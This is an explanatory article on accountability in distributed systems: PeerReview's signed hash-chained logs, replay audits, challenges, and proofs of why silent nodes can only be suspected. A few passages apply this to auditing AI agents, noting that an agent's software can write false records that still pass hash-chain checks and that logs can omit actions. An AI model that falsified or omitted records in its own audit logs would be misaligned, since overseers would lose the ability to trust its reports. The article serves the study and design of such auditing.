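# Limits of log-based accountability: omission, unresponsive nodes and unverifiable outside inputs

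## How does a log let others prove what a node did?

A distributed system is a group of computers or programs that do a job together by sending messages over a network. Often no single party runs all of it. For example, competing network providers route the internet's traffic between them, and when a route broke, their administrators used to work out by telephone whose fault it was. Each administrator can look inside only her own machines, and her employer may prefer that she reveal little. A distributed system is accountable if its participants can find out which of them misbehaved and prove it to the others. In *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel achieve this by having every participant sign what it does, keep a record that it cannot alter undetected, and let others inspect that record.

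The same three researchers turned the idea into a working system in *PeerReview* (2007) and tried it on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system for streaming media to many viewers. PeerReview detects faults after they happen, whereas systems that run a service on several machines at once can use the correct machines to mask the faulty ones. Detection is therefore little help where one bad act does lasting harm, such as a cash machine paying out money it should not, but it does deter misbehavior and establish who was to blame.

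Interest in such records has grown with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists auditability, including tamper-evidence, among its principles for autonomous agents. The theory is older than these agents, and a very small example can explain it.

### Nodes, signatures and hashes

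A node is a server, program or agent that takes part in the system and has its own signing key. Each node has a protocol, a set of rules that determines what it should send in response to what it receives. A node is correct if it follows its protocol and faulty if it departs from it in any way, whether by accident, as with a botched software update, or on purpose, as with fraud.

A node is faulty only if it breaks the protocol as written. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system whose users may declare any amount of space as their contribution. A user who declares zero is freeloading but still correct, because the protocol allows it. If the protocol required a minimum contribution, the same user would be faulty and the others could catch him.

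Proving what a node did from its log relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the data's hash. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint. A node signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is the node's and that the message has not changed since. PeerReview also requires each key to belong to one lasting identity, because otherwise a node caught cheating could come back under a new name.

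### A server with ten units to lend

Haeberlen and colleagues explain their system with a toy protocol. A server, B, has 10 units of a resource to lend, such as storage space. A client that wants k units sends REQUEST_k, waits for GRANT_k, uses the units, and sends RELEASE_k when it finishes. B tracks N, the number of units still free. If N is at least k, B sends GRANT_k and subtracts k from N. Otherwise, B sets the request aside until enough units come back.

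Suppose client C asks for 5 units and gets them, which leaves N at 5. Client A then asks for 8. A correct server would keep A waiting until C's release arrived, and then send the grant. B can go wrong in two ways. It can send GRANT_8 at once, which means it has lent 13 units when it had only 10. Or it can ignore A's request, never acknowledging it or sending a grant.

The names for these faults come from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*. A commission fault is sending a message, or a combination of messages, that no correct node would send. An omission fault is not sending a message that a correct node would send. The early grant is a commission fault, and of the awkward kind that lies in a combination. A asked for 8 and received 8. C asked for 5 and received 5. Neither client has anything to complain of, and the fault appears only when somebody lays the two exchanges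 side by side and finds no release between them. (Had B answered A's request for 8 with a grant of 5, A would have noticed alone.)

### Chaining the log

Somebody must be able to put the two exchanges together without trusting A, B or C. For this purpose B keeps a log, a list of everything that goes into and comes out of its software, in order. Just before B does anything wrong, its log has three entries:

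| Number s_k | Type t_k | Content c_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RECV | REQUEST_5 from C |
| 2 | SEND | GRANT_5 to C |
| 3 | RECV | REQUEST_8 from A |

B also computes a hash for each entry, by the rule

h_k = H(h_(k-1) || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

where H is the hash function and || means joining strings end to end. The hash of the entry before goes into the hash of the next one, and the chain starts from a value h_0 that everyone knows. For B's log this gives:

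- h_1 = H(h_0 || 1 || RECV || H(REQUEST_5 from C))
- h_2 = H(h_1 || 2 || SEND || H(GRANT_5 to C))
- h_3 = H(h_2 || 3 || RECV || H(REQUEST_8 from A))

If B later changes the 5 in its first entry to a 2, h_1 changes. That changes h_2, which is computed from h_1, and h_3, which is computed from h_2. Dropping an entry or swapping two of them has the same effect.

The chain alone does not restrain B, however, because B can alter the first entry, recompute all the later hashes and present a chain without a flaw. B can no longer do this undetectably once somebody else holds an authenticator, which is a statement of an entry's number and hash signed by B. When B gives A the authenticator for entry 3, B commits itself to all three entries, including its dealings with C, which A has never seen and cannot work out from the hash. If B later produces a log whose third hash is not h_3, A can show any third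 party the log and the authenticator, which both come from B and contradict each other. A log protected in this way is tamper-evident, meaning that B can still change it but the change will show. Authenticators also take little space, at 156 bytes each in the 2007 implementation.

Authenticators are useful only if they reach other nodes, so PeerReview attaches them to ordinary messages. Every message carries the sender's authenticator for the log entry that records the sending. The receiver must log the message and reply with an acknowledgement that carries the receiver's authenticator for the entry that records the receipt. After B has acknowledged A's request, A holds B's signature on entry 3, and B can no longer deny that the request arrived. An entry for a received message must also include the sender's authenticator, so B cannot log a RELEASE_5 that C never sent.

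### Witnesses and replay

A and C each hold evidence about B, but it is of little use until someone combines it. PeerReview gives every node a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that collect evidence about it and audit its log. A and C pass B's authenticators on to B's witnesses. Depending on the system, one organisation might set aside a few machines as witnesses, or the customers of a web service might act as witnesses for the server they depend on. The design assumes that at least one node among B and its witnesses is correct. If they are all faulty, B's faults may go unnoticed, but even then no correct node will expose a node that is not faulty.

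B has two ways to hide the early grant. One is to keep two logs, one for C that holds a request and a grant for 5 units, and one for A that holds a request and a grant for 8. Each log looks correct by itself. To catch this, a witness takes the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered of B's authenticators, asks B for all the entries from one to the other, and recomputes the hashes. Every authenticator B has signed must lie on that one chain. Here both logs have an entry number 2, and B has signed a different hash for each, so no single chain can contain both.

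B could instead keep one log and add the GRANT_8 as entry 4. The witnesses check the log by replay, running a reference copy of B's software on the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with the logged ones. The copy starts with 10 free units, grants C's request for 5, and has 5 left, as in the log. When it receives A's request for 8, it has too few units and sends nothing, but B's log has a grant at that point. Leaving the entry out would not have helped B, because A received B's authenticator for it along with the grant.

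The witness now has a stretch of log that breaks the protocol, along with B's signature on the hash at its end. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (2006), an earlier outline of the system by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, calls this a "signed confession". Anyone with the reference copy can repeat the test without trusting the witness. B's status becomes exposed, meaning that there is a proof of its misbehaviour that anyone can check. The status is permanent because the proof stays valid.

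Haeberlen and colleagues tested the method on ePOST, a peer-to-peer email service. In one experiment, they set up three faulty nodes that together held all the full copies of a stored object. When another node looked the object up, the three replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, although the node that had stored the object and the node that asked for it were never online at the same time.

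The hardest requirement for replay is that the software be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise a correct node could fail the test. Ordinary programs are seldom deterministic because they draw random numbers, read the clock and run jobs in parallel. PeerReview therefore records each source of variation. The program's saved state includes the seed of its random number generator, the log gives the time of every event, and parallel jobs either finish in a fixed order or have their order logged. For a Linux file server, this took a 467-line change to the kernel. The witness needs a reference copy of the software from a source it trusts. If all nodes run the same program, its own copy will do. It also needs a snapshot of the node's state from which to start, or it would have to replay the node's whole history at every audit.

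The demand for determinism is hardest to meet with AI agents. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), models on shared servers do so even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding effects and the way the server groups requests. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) apply signed records and replay to groups of AI agents and the machines they command. Their replay is exact only if the operator has fixed the model's weights, serves the model deterministically and runs the environment from a known seed. If the model is hosted elsewhere, their check becomes a statistical one over repeated runs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes another approach, which is to record each of the model's answers and reuse it during replay instead of calling the model again. This makes replay deterministic, but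 it tests only the software around the model and takes the model's answers as given.

### When the log holds nothing

B's other fault, ignoring A's request, leaves the witnesses nothing to replay. B signs no acknowledgement and writes no entry, so its log is the same as that of a correct server that the request never reached. A can show its own signed request, but that proves only that A wrote it. A third node cannot tell whether A never sent the request, B received it and denies receiving it, or the network lost it.

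A can still have the witnesses send the request to B again as a challenge, which is an evidence-backed request that a correct node could answer. B is suspected until it answers, whereas exposure is permanent. PeerReview guarantees that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects one forever, but an honest server with a bad connection may well be suspected for hours.

So far every input to B has been a message from another node that signs and logs. Many systems also take in outside input, which is data from a source that keeps no accountable log, such as a user, a sensor or a web page. *PeerReview* gives the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log would hold a gale reading followed by a message announcing a gale. The chain would be intact and the replay would match, since the software handled the reading correctly. Haeberlen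 and colleagues note that finding the fault would require additional information, such as data from other stations in the area or a satellite image.

Log-based accountability has three limits. When a node stays silent, the others can usually suspect it but cannot prove it faulty. A log can also pass every check of its signatures and hashes and still omit some of its writer's actions. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found it in *Hearsay* when they made the software that runs an AI agent write 28 false records and its hash chain verified on all of them. Finally, a log cannot show whether information from a user, a sensor or a web page was true.

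## Why can a wrong message be proved but a missing one only suspected?

When server B ignores client A's request for 8 units, A has only its own signed request. A correct B would have acknowledged the request, even while another client held 5 of the 10 units. Suppose A adopts a rule for convicting B, such as "guilty after one hour without an acknowledgement". Two hypothetical scenarios show the problem with this rule.

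In one case, A's request reaches B at once and B discards it. In the other, B correctly logs the request and signs an acknowledgement, but the network takes two hours to deliver the acknowledgement to A. For the first hour, A has sent the same message and received nothing in both cases, so any rule A follows that convicts the faulty B would also convict the correct one.

Waiting longer cannot prove that B ignored A when the network is asynchronous, meaning that nobody knows an upper limit on how long a message may take. If a rule convicts B after a week without an acknowledgement, the acknowledgement might have taken eight days. Other nodes cannot prove it either. If B answers client C promptly but not A, B may be ignoring A, or the network may be delivering C's messages and delaying A's. If witnesses send the request to B themselves and get no reply, B may be ignoring them all, or the network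 may be slow for them all. A rule that never convicts anyone protects an innocent B but also lets a guilty B ignore A forever.

Network delay is the only explanation for B's silence that would not make B faulty. A crashed server counts as faulty in this theory, even if nobody is to blame, because a correct node must keep responding. Anyone who treats a month of silence as proof of a fault is assuming a limit on how long the network can delay messages, and the result does change if such a limit is known.

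Suppose B keeps one log for A and another for C, and signs two different hashes for entry number 2. A correct node signs only one hash per entry. The network can delay, lose or reorder the two signed statements, but it cannot produce B's signature on a second hash, so if both statements exist, B must be faulty. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) turns this into a definition, in which a set of messages is a proof of guilt for a node if those messages cannot appear in any execution of the protocol where the node is correct.

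A set of messages that proves a fault convinces a judge who was not there, and it remains proof because later messages only add to the set. If B does not answer A's request, its silence adds no messages, so A can show only the request, which also appears in many executions where B behaves correctly.

### Facts, evidence and plausible executions

In *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), Haeberlen and Kuznetsov extend this reasoning to every protocol and every kind of fault. An execution is the sequence of events in one run of a system, where each event records what a node received and what it sent in response. No node can observe a whole execution, because it cannot see inside the others, but each message it receives rules out some executions. For example, once A holds B's signed acknowledgement, A can rule out every execution in which B never sent one.

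Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a fact as the set of executions that are still possible. A node that knows two facts keeps only the executions in both. If no remaining execution has every member of a group behaving correctly, then at least one member of that group is faulty.

Different nodes know different facts, so they have to share them, but faulty nodes may lie. A correct node therefore accepts a fact from another node only with evidence, which is a message that nobody could have received unless the fact were true. In practice, the evidence consists of signed messages, which nodes can forward with the signature intact.

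The theorems assume that evidence can show only that a node sent or received a message, not, for example, what a user typed or what a processor computed. The sender's signature proves that it sent the message, and a signed message from the receiver that contains the original proves receipt. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov warn that their results may not hold in systems with known time limits or more powerful cryptography, where nodes may be able to prove more. In their 2006 outline of PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues had suggested one way to prove more, attestation, in which a machine's hardware certifies the software it runs.

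Under this assumption, facts are either positive, about messages that nodes sent or received, or negative, about messages that they did not send or did not receive. A positive fact stays true, but "A has received no acknowledgement" may be true at noon and false at one o'clock. In the theory an execution goes on forever, so the full negative fact is that A never receives an acknowledgement, which A cannot know at any point.

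Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also assume that the network eventually delivers every message. Senders can ensure this by resending, as long as the network is not down permanently. Without this assumption, a correct B might have every reply lost and look the same, even in the long run, as a B that never replied.

### Four classes of fault

Classifying a fault involves an execution and two groups of nodes, the observers (O) and the suspects (S). The observers are all correct and share everything they know. At least one suspect is faulty, and the observers' task is to name a suspect. The smaller S is, the more precisely the observers locate the fault.

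Write φ+ for the observers' positive facts and φ± for their positive and negative facts together. Write π(facts, group) for the executions that fit the facts and in which every member of the group is correct. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call these the plausible executions. Three such sets decide the class:

- P1 = π(φ±, all nodes). These executions fit all the facts, and every node in the system is correct.
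- P2 = π(φ±, O ∪ S). These fit all the facts, and the observers and suspects are correct, whatever the other nodes do.
- P3 = π(φ+, O ∪ S). These fit the positive facts, and the observers and suspects are correct.

P1 lies inside P2, because P2 requires fewer nodes to be correct. P2 lies inside P3, because P3 has fewer facts to fit. Every fault therefore falls into exactly one of four patterns: none of the three is empty, only P1 is empty, P1 and P2 are empty, or all three are empty.

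| Class | P1 | P2 | P3 | What the observers can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | not empty | not empty | not empty | Perhaps nothing is wrong |
| Ambiguous | empty | not empty | not empty | Somebody is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects |
| Omission | empty | empty | not empty | A suspect is faulty, if some message never comes |
| Commission | empty | empty | empty | A suspect is faulty, whatever happens later |

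Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use a small sum to show why a fault can be hard to locate. Two senders each send a number from 1 to 10 to an adder, which sends the total to a receiver. The receiver gets 23. Since the total can be at most 20, something is wrong, but the receiver cannot tell who is at fault. The senders may have been honest and sent 7 and 5, with the adder misreporting the total. The adder may have been honest and received 18 and 5, or 11 and 12. All three may also be faulty, with the senders sending 81 and 19. In the example, the first sender actually sent 12, which is out of range, the second sent 5, and the adder reported 23 instead of 17.

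If the suspects are the two senders and the adder, this is a commission fault, because three correct nodes could never produce a 23. If the only suspect is the adder, it is an ambiguous fault, because a correct adder would report 23 after receiving 18 and 5. The observers have the same information in both cases. Enlarging the group of suspects makes the fault detectable but locates it less exactly.

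Small changes to the example produce the other fault classes. Suppose the three nodes collude, the senders send 7 and 5, and the adder reports 14. The receiver can't tell that the total is wrong, since 14 is a possible total, so the fault is non-observable. If the receiver never gets a number, the three have committed an omission fault. The positive facts alone would allow an execution in which all three behave correctly and the total arrives. Only the negative fact that it never arrives rules this out.

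A node can commit a non-observable fault without colluding with others. Each node in the model has a terminal, a source of local input that other nodes cannot observe. If a user types 3 and the node sends 7, the other nodes cannot distinguish this from a correct execution in which the user typed 7. For the same reason, they cannot detect a false outside input, such as Haeberlen and colleagues' example of a storage node that falsely reports a full disk.

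### Why no detector can catch the first two classes

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that no detector can handle non-observable or ambiguous faults. A detector here can be any extension of the original protocol that does the same work in the same way, with any added messages, logs and audits. At every correct node, it repeatedly outputs a list of the nodes it currently classifies as faulty.

Their proof for non-observable faults generalizes the two-worlds argument. Because the fault is non-observable, there is an execution, the good run, that has no faulty node and fits everything the observers know. The proof then constructs a bad run in which all the nodes outside the observers' group collude and share their signing keys. These nodes commit the fault among themselves, but they send the observers exactly the messages they would have sent in the good run, in the same order, including every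 message the detector calls for.

Some of the messages the colluders must send may contain a message signed by an observer. They cannot forge that signature, but the observer did send the message to one of them, who can share it with the rest. Since the network has no time limit, there is always time to pass it on.

The observers therefore receive the same messages in both runs and, because they run the same deterministic software, issue the same lists. No series of lists can be right for both runs, because in the bad run the lists must, from some point on, always include a suspect, while in the good run they must keep clearing that suspect because everyone is correct.

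The proof for ambiguous faults differs only in its second run, where the suspects are all correct and a node outside their group is faulty. The observers again receive the same messages in both runs, so if their lists settle on a suspect in the first run, they will name the same node in the second, where it is correct.

### How a silence can be detectable but not provable

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also prove that detection is possible for both of the remaining classes, commission and omission. The result for omission seems to clash with the two worlds of A and B, in which A could never convict. The answer lies in what they require of a detector:

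- Completeness: for every fault of the class, some correct node eventually has at least one of the suspects on all its lists.
- Accuracy: each correct node is absent from infinitely many of the lists that any other correct node issues.
- Agreement, which is optional: if one correct node eventually has some node on all its lists, so does every other correct node.

The accuracy condition allows A to list a correct B for a month, clear it briefly and list it again, as long as A always clears B again eventually. A detector for silence can therefore list B while an answer is overdue and remove it when the answer comes. If B is ignoring A, the answer never comes and B stays on the list, as completeness requires. If the network is slow, the answer arrives and A clears B, as accuracy requires. The detector meets both conditions over an infinite run, but while A is waiting, it cannot tell which case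 it is in. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's "detection" of an omission is thus only suspicion, and they write that there is "no self-contained proof of an omission fault". *Vigil* (2026), a study of validators that go silent selectively, makes the same objection to punishing a breach of a promise to respond eventually, because nobody can establish the breach at any finite time.

Even this mild condition takes some care to meet. A busy correct server always has a recent request it has not yet answered, so a simple detector would list it at every check. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's detector remembers the oldest unanswered request. When that request appears in the server's history, the detector issues one list without the server, even if newer requests are still waiting. If a server refuses one particular request, that request eventually becomes the oldest and remains unanswered, so the server stays on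 the list.

Detecting a commission fault produces proof rather than only suspicion. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov have each node attach its complete history so far to the messages it forwards, which commits it to that history. The witnesses look for a history that breaks the protocol, or for two histories from the same node where neither continues the other. Either way, the proof consists of at most two signed messages, which any other node can check.

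The lists in this theory call a node "faulty" whether it is late or has signed a contradiction. PeerReview instead marks a late node "suspected" and a node that has signed a contradiction "exposed". In their 2006 outline, Haeberlen and colleagues describe a node that receives a request for a service it is supposed to grant. If it refuses, its signed refusal helps to prove it faulty. If it pretends that the request never arrived, the others can only suspect it. So a node that denies the service by staying silent leaves less evidence than one that refuses.

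### What detection costs

Suspecting a silent node also costs more than proving a bad message. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov measure the cost as the number of messages that correct nodes must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original protocol. From here on let N be the number of nodes and f the largest number that may be faulty. With N = 10 and f = 5, the costs are:

| Kind of fault | Without agreement | With agreement |
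|---|---|---|
| Commission | f + 2 = 7 | f + 2 = 7 |
| Omission | 3f + 4 = 19 | (N − 1)² = 81 |

These bounds are exact, meaning that some detector achieves each figure and no detector can do better. The first three require that f + 2 be less than N. The last requires that f lie between (N − 1)/2 and N − 2. Ten nodes with five faulty meet both conditions, since 7 is less than 10, and 5 lies between 4.5 and 8.

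To prove a commission fault, some node must see both parts of a contradiction. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use a protocol whose only commission fault is sending the same string to two different nodes. Neither recipient can detect this alone, so at least one correct node has to learn of both messages. Since five nodes may be faulty, it takes six witnesses to guarantee a correct one, which makes seven messages in total, the original and six copies. The witnesses cannot reduce this number by waiting and sending copies in batches, because any message may be the last, and a contradiction could then go undetected.

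Detecting an omission requires more information than detecting a wrong message, because a witness has to know whether a reply was due. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's example protocol, a node that has received a certain quantity of numbers must reply if their sum is even. A witness that misses one of the numbers cannot tell whether the sum is even, so it cannot tell whether silence is a fault.

The witness must also make sure that the numbers arrived. If a faulty sender claims to have sent a number but never did, the recipient is not at fault for failing to respond. So the witness forwards each message to the recipient. Each of the six witnesses adds three messages: one from the sender to the witness, one from the witness to the recipient, and one from the recipient back to the witness. With the original message, the total is 1 + 3 × 6 = 19.

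Agreeing on a commission fault adds nothing to the average communication overhead in the long run. The proof is small, any node can verify it, and each faulty node has to be exposed only once, so a system of ten nodes needs at most ten rounds of broadcasting however long it runs.

A missing message leaves no proof that would settle the matter. Suppose A sends B a ping, to which B must reply with a pong, and no pong comes. The other nine nodes must then agree to suspect B. Since five nodes may be faulty, no small group can safely decide for the rest, so the nine have to use reliable broadcast, in which each of them relays the news to the other eight. That takes 9 × 8 = 72 messages. Each of the nine also has to forward the ping to B, in case A never sent it, for a total of 81.

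Then the delayed pings reach B, which was correct all along. B answers each of the nine, and the nine must agree to clear B, which takes another 72 messages. The ping and the pong together took 162 messages, or 81 each. Nothing is left in transit and no node is under suspicion, so the sequence can start again with the next ping. With unlucky network delays, it can repeat indefinitely.

If a majority of nodes were known to be correct, a fixed group of 2f + 1 nodes could decide and the rest could follow its majority. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov estimate that this takes about N × (2f + 1) messages. With 100 nodes, at most 5 of them faulty (f = 5), that is about 1,100 messages, compared with 9,801 for the general method.

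All these figures are message counts and don't include message size, which matters because the detectors in the proofs attach entire histories. PeerReview avoids attaching them by sending hashes. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also expect the number of messages to fall substantially if a detector only has to catch faults with high probability.

### From crashed machines to dishonest ones

Detectors that may be wrong and may later revise their output are older than accountability. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies processes that can fail only by crashing, that is, by stopping for good. Researchers had known since 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that processes in an asynchronous system reach a common decision if even one of them may crash. Chandra and Toueg trace this to the difficulty of telling whether a process has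 crashed or is merely "very slow".

Their solution gives each process a module that keeps a list of suspected processes and may add and remove names any number of times. In a typical implementation, every process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If a process receives no message from another for some time, it adds that process to its list. If a message then arrives, it removes the name and waits longer before suspecting that process again.

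Chandra and Toueg showed that fairly poor detectors are enough to reach a decision if a majority of processes are correct. Every crashed process must eventually be permanently suspected by some correct process, and there must eventually be at least one correct process that no correct process suspects. No algorithm can guarantee even this in an asynchronous system, because the network may keep causing false alarms about every process. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's accuracy condition is achievable because it doesn't require the false alarms to stop.

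Chandra and Toueg also wanted mistaken suspicions to do no harm, so they required that a correct process be able to keep working even if every other process suspects it. The Isis system of the time instead forced a wrongly suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true.

Kihlstrom, Moser and Melliar-Smith (2003) extended fault detection to Byzantine faults, in which a node may do anything, including lie. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov credit them as the first to study such detection explicitly. The 2003 paper informally defines omission and commission, but only for consensus and broadcast protocols. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that it also assumes that nodes broadcast every message and know when to expect messages from one another. PeerReview needs neither assumption.

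### Which broken agreements leave proof?

Much of the later work concerns agreement protocols, which a group of nodes uses to settle on one value, such as the next block of transactions in a blockchain. The nodes vote by sending signed messages. A protocol for ten nodes that tolerates three faulty ones must be able to decide on seven votes, because three votes may never come and the other nodes cannot tell a silent node from a slow one.

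Suppose that four of the ten nodes are faulty and the network temporarily splits the six correct nodes into two groups of three. The faulty nodes vote for one value with the first group and a different value with the second. Each group counts 3 + 4 = 7 votes and decides, so the two decisions conflict. According to *Scalable Accountability* (2026), no protocol for n nodes that tolerates t faults can prevent disagreement during a period of asynchrony once n − 2t nodes are faulty. Here n = 10 and t = 3, so the limit is 10 − 6 = 4.

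The four have left proof, however, because each signed two conflicting votes. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) shows this for a version of PBFT, a widely studied agreement protocol, in which nodes sign every message. If two honest nodes output different values, the certificates of votes behind the two outputs prove at least t + 1 nodes guilty, which is again four out of ten. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2023) made this a general goal. A protocol that meets it reaches agreement whenever agreement is possible, and when correct nodes disagree, it supplies proof against n − 2t of the culprits.

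Signed votes do not guarantee proof of who was at fault. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (2021) proves that an agreement protocol designed for the blockchain Algorand can end in disagreement with no sure way to identify a culprit. The proof again uses two worlds, with different faulty nodes in each. It assumes a judge who names at least one faulty node after every disagreement and never names an honest one, then derives a contradiction. Tracing a broken agreement to the faulty nodes therefore depends on the protocol's design as well as on signatures.

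The four faulty nodes in the example could also not vote. The six correct nodes could then never reach seven votes, so the protocol would stall without anyone having signed anything improper. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint family of agreement protocols, explains that nodes can lose their security deposits for signing two conflicting votes in the same round, but that a vote a node withheld looks just like one the network dropped.

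Some faults fall between the provable and the merely suspected, such as when a node sends its proposal to only some of the others. *Cadence* (2026) uses the split in the other nodes' signed votes as publicly checkable proof that the proposal went out to only some of them. But blaming the proposer for the slower procedure that follows requires assuming that the network delivered messages on time, because in an asynchronous network a correct proposer can also miss the fast procedure.

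A dishonest node can exploit the difference between proof and suspicion. Lewis-Pye, O'Grady and Clabby (2026), in *Multimmit*, analyse "greedy" leaders, who want their blocks accepted and avoid any misbehaviour that others could prove. In some protocols, such a leader can censor a transaction by leaving it out of its proposal. Multimmit discourages this without proving anything against the leader, because voters can add new blocks that the leader omitted. If an honest node's block reaches all the correct nodes before they vote, the leader can keep it out only by preventing any decision in its own turn, and so loses whatever reward it would have earned.

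## How does a challenge turn silence into a suspicion that others can check?

When server B ignores client A's request, A cannot prove it. But A can pass the request to others, who can send it to B and see whether B answers. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore accept as "verifiable evidence" against a node either a proof of misbehaviour or a challenge that the node did not answer. A third party can check a proof without contacting the node, but to check a challenge it has to send the challenge to the node and wait for an answer.

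Challenges would be unnecessary if the nodes had a relay they all trusted. Haeberlen and colleagues start from a design called FullReview, in which such a relay delivers every message to all the nodes at once and in the same order, and each node keeps a log about every other node. If B owes A a reply according to the logs, everyone suspects B until the reply comes. Nobody can dispute that A sent the request, since everyone saw it. But no real network has such a relay, and the work grows at least with the square of the number of nodes. PeerReview drops the relay, so A needs another way to convince the others that B owes it a reply.

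### From an unanswered message to a suspicion

The procedure runs as follows when A asks B for 8 units.

1. A logs REQUEST_8 and sends it to B with its authenticator. It adds the hash of the entry before, so that B can recompute the new hash and check the signature. If the signature is bad, B discards the message.
2. B logs the receipt and returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator.
3. If no valid acknowledgement arrives, A resends the request several times. Then it gives up, marks B suspected and sends a challenge to B's witnesses.
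4. The witnesses check that a correct B could answer the challenge, and forward it to B.
5. If B does not answer, the witnesses also mark B suspected, and they keep the challenge.
6. Other nodes regularly ask B's witnesses for open challenges. Client C fetches A's challenge, checks it and marks B suspected too. In practice C needs to ask only about nodes it deals with, directly or indirectly.
7. When a message from B reaches C, C sends B the challenge. Once B has validly answered every open challenge, C marks it trusted, which is PeerReview's word for a node with no open challenge and no proof against it.

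Correct nodes can refuse to deal with B in the meantime, which gives B a reason to answer. How long A waits in step 3 does not matter much. If A stops waiting too early, B answers the challenge and the suspicion ends after a few extra messages.

Because of the last two steps, C does not have to trust anyone's claims about B. Even if A and the witnesses are lying together, C has the challenge, can verify that a correct node could answer it, and can send it to B directly.

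### What a challenge must contain

PeerReview has two types of challenge. A send challenge is for a message that a node has not acknowledged, and it contains that message and the sender's authenticator. An audit challenge is a request for all of a node's log entries from one entry to a later one, and it contains the authenticators that the node signed for those two entries.

Both are built so that a correct node can always answer. If B gets a send challenge for a message it received long ago, it sends the old acknowledgement again. If it never received the message, it accepts the message now and acknowledges it. So a lying A, who never sent the request and claims that B ignored it, achieves only the delivery of its own request. With an audit challenge, B's signatures on the two authenticators show that B claimed to have both entries. A correct B kept everything in between and can send it.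 (Nodes do eventually delete old entries, but only after months.)

Without this evidence, a false accuser could keep a correct node under suspicion permanently. Suppose A demanded entries 1 to 500 from B, whose log has only three. B could not comply, however often the witnesses and C repeated the demand. PeerReview's nodes immediately discard such a demand because it lacks B's signature on an entry numbered 500.

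An answer, whether an acknowledgement or a stretch of log, clears B only if B has signed it and the hashes fit. C can therefore accept an answer that B gave to somebody else. An unsigned stretch of log with wrong hashes does not count for or against B, since the witness who presents it might have written it.

### One audit, four outcomes

This example follows PeerReview's rules, but the times are invented. B acknowledged C's request for 5 units in entry 1 of its log and A's request for 8 units in entry 3. A witness, W, has received the authenticators for both entries. At 10:00 W sends B an audit challenge for entries 1 to 3 and gives it five minutes to answer. C asks W about B at 10:30, and B sends C an ordinary message at 11:20.

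| Time | Good answer | Contradictory answer | Late answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | B sends the three entries and the hashes match | B sends signed entries, but the third hash is wrong; W exposes B | Nothing arrives | Nothing arrives |
| 10:05 | W trusts B | B stays exposed | W suspects B | W suspects B |
| 10:30 | C finds no open challenge | C fetches the proof, checks it and exposes B | C fetches the challenge and suspects B | C fetches the challenge and suspects B |
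| 11:20 | C deals with B as usual | C ignores B | C sends B the challenge | C sends B the challenge |
| 11:21 | | | B sends the three entries; C clears B | Nothing arrives; C still suspects B |

In the first case W goes on to replay the entries, and B must pass that test as well.

In the second case, B wants to hide A's request. It sends a log that omits the request and lists C's release of the 5 units third. W computes the hash of that third entry, and it differs from the one B signed for A. W now holds B's signature on two different third entries. C can check both signatures itself, so it does not have to contact B at 10:30.

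In the third case, B's connection was down from 9:58 until 11:15. Until 11:20, W and C give B the same status as a node that refuses to answer. B's answer to C also clears B of suspicion for W and everyone else who receives it.

In the last case, C has slightly more evidence against B at 11:21 than before, because B can evidently reach C and has still not sent the entries. This is not proof, because the network may have lost the answer. If B never answers, its status will not change.

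### What PeerReview guarantees

In Haeberlen and colleagues' guarantees, the history of a message is the sender's record of everything it received and sent, up to and including that message. A history is valid if a correct node could have produced it. Two histories of the same node are consistent if one is the beginning of the other. A message is observable if a correct node received it, or received a later message that traces back to it through a chain of logged receipts.

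A node is detectably faulty if it has sent an observable message with an invalid history, or two observable messages with inconsistent histories. B's early grant of 8 units is an example of the first, and keeping one log for A and another for C is an example of the second. A node is detectably ignorant if it is not detectably faulty but some correct node sent it a message, and no observable message it sends has a history that includes receiving that message.

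PeerReview makes two promises about catching faults, which together are its completeness:

- Every correct node eventually suspects every detectably ignorant node, forever.
- If a node is detectably faulty because of some message, every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects either that node or one of its faulty accomplices.

It makes two more about sparing the innocent, which are its accuracy:

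- No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

The first accuracy promise holds because a correct node can construct a valid answer to either type of challenge, and the network eventually delivers it. The second holds because a correct node never signs two different hashes for the same entry number, and its log always passes replay.

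If B is ignorant, meaning it never admits receiving A's request, A's challenge stays open. Only a signed acknowledgement can close the challenge, and that acknowledgement would put the request in B's history.

The definition of ignorance covers only a refusal to acknowledge. If a node acknowledges a request and then fails to act on it, the acknowledgement makes that failure provable. Suppose B acknowledges A's request for 8 units, and C later releases its 5. The reference copy will then send GRANT_8. If B's log continues with other entries but has no grant at that point, the replay fails and the witnesses can expose B.

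None of the four promises includes a deadline. Each says what will happen eventually, or what will never happen.

### Why the culprit may go free

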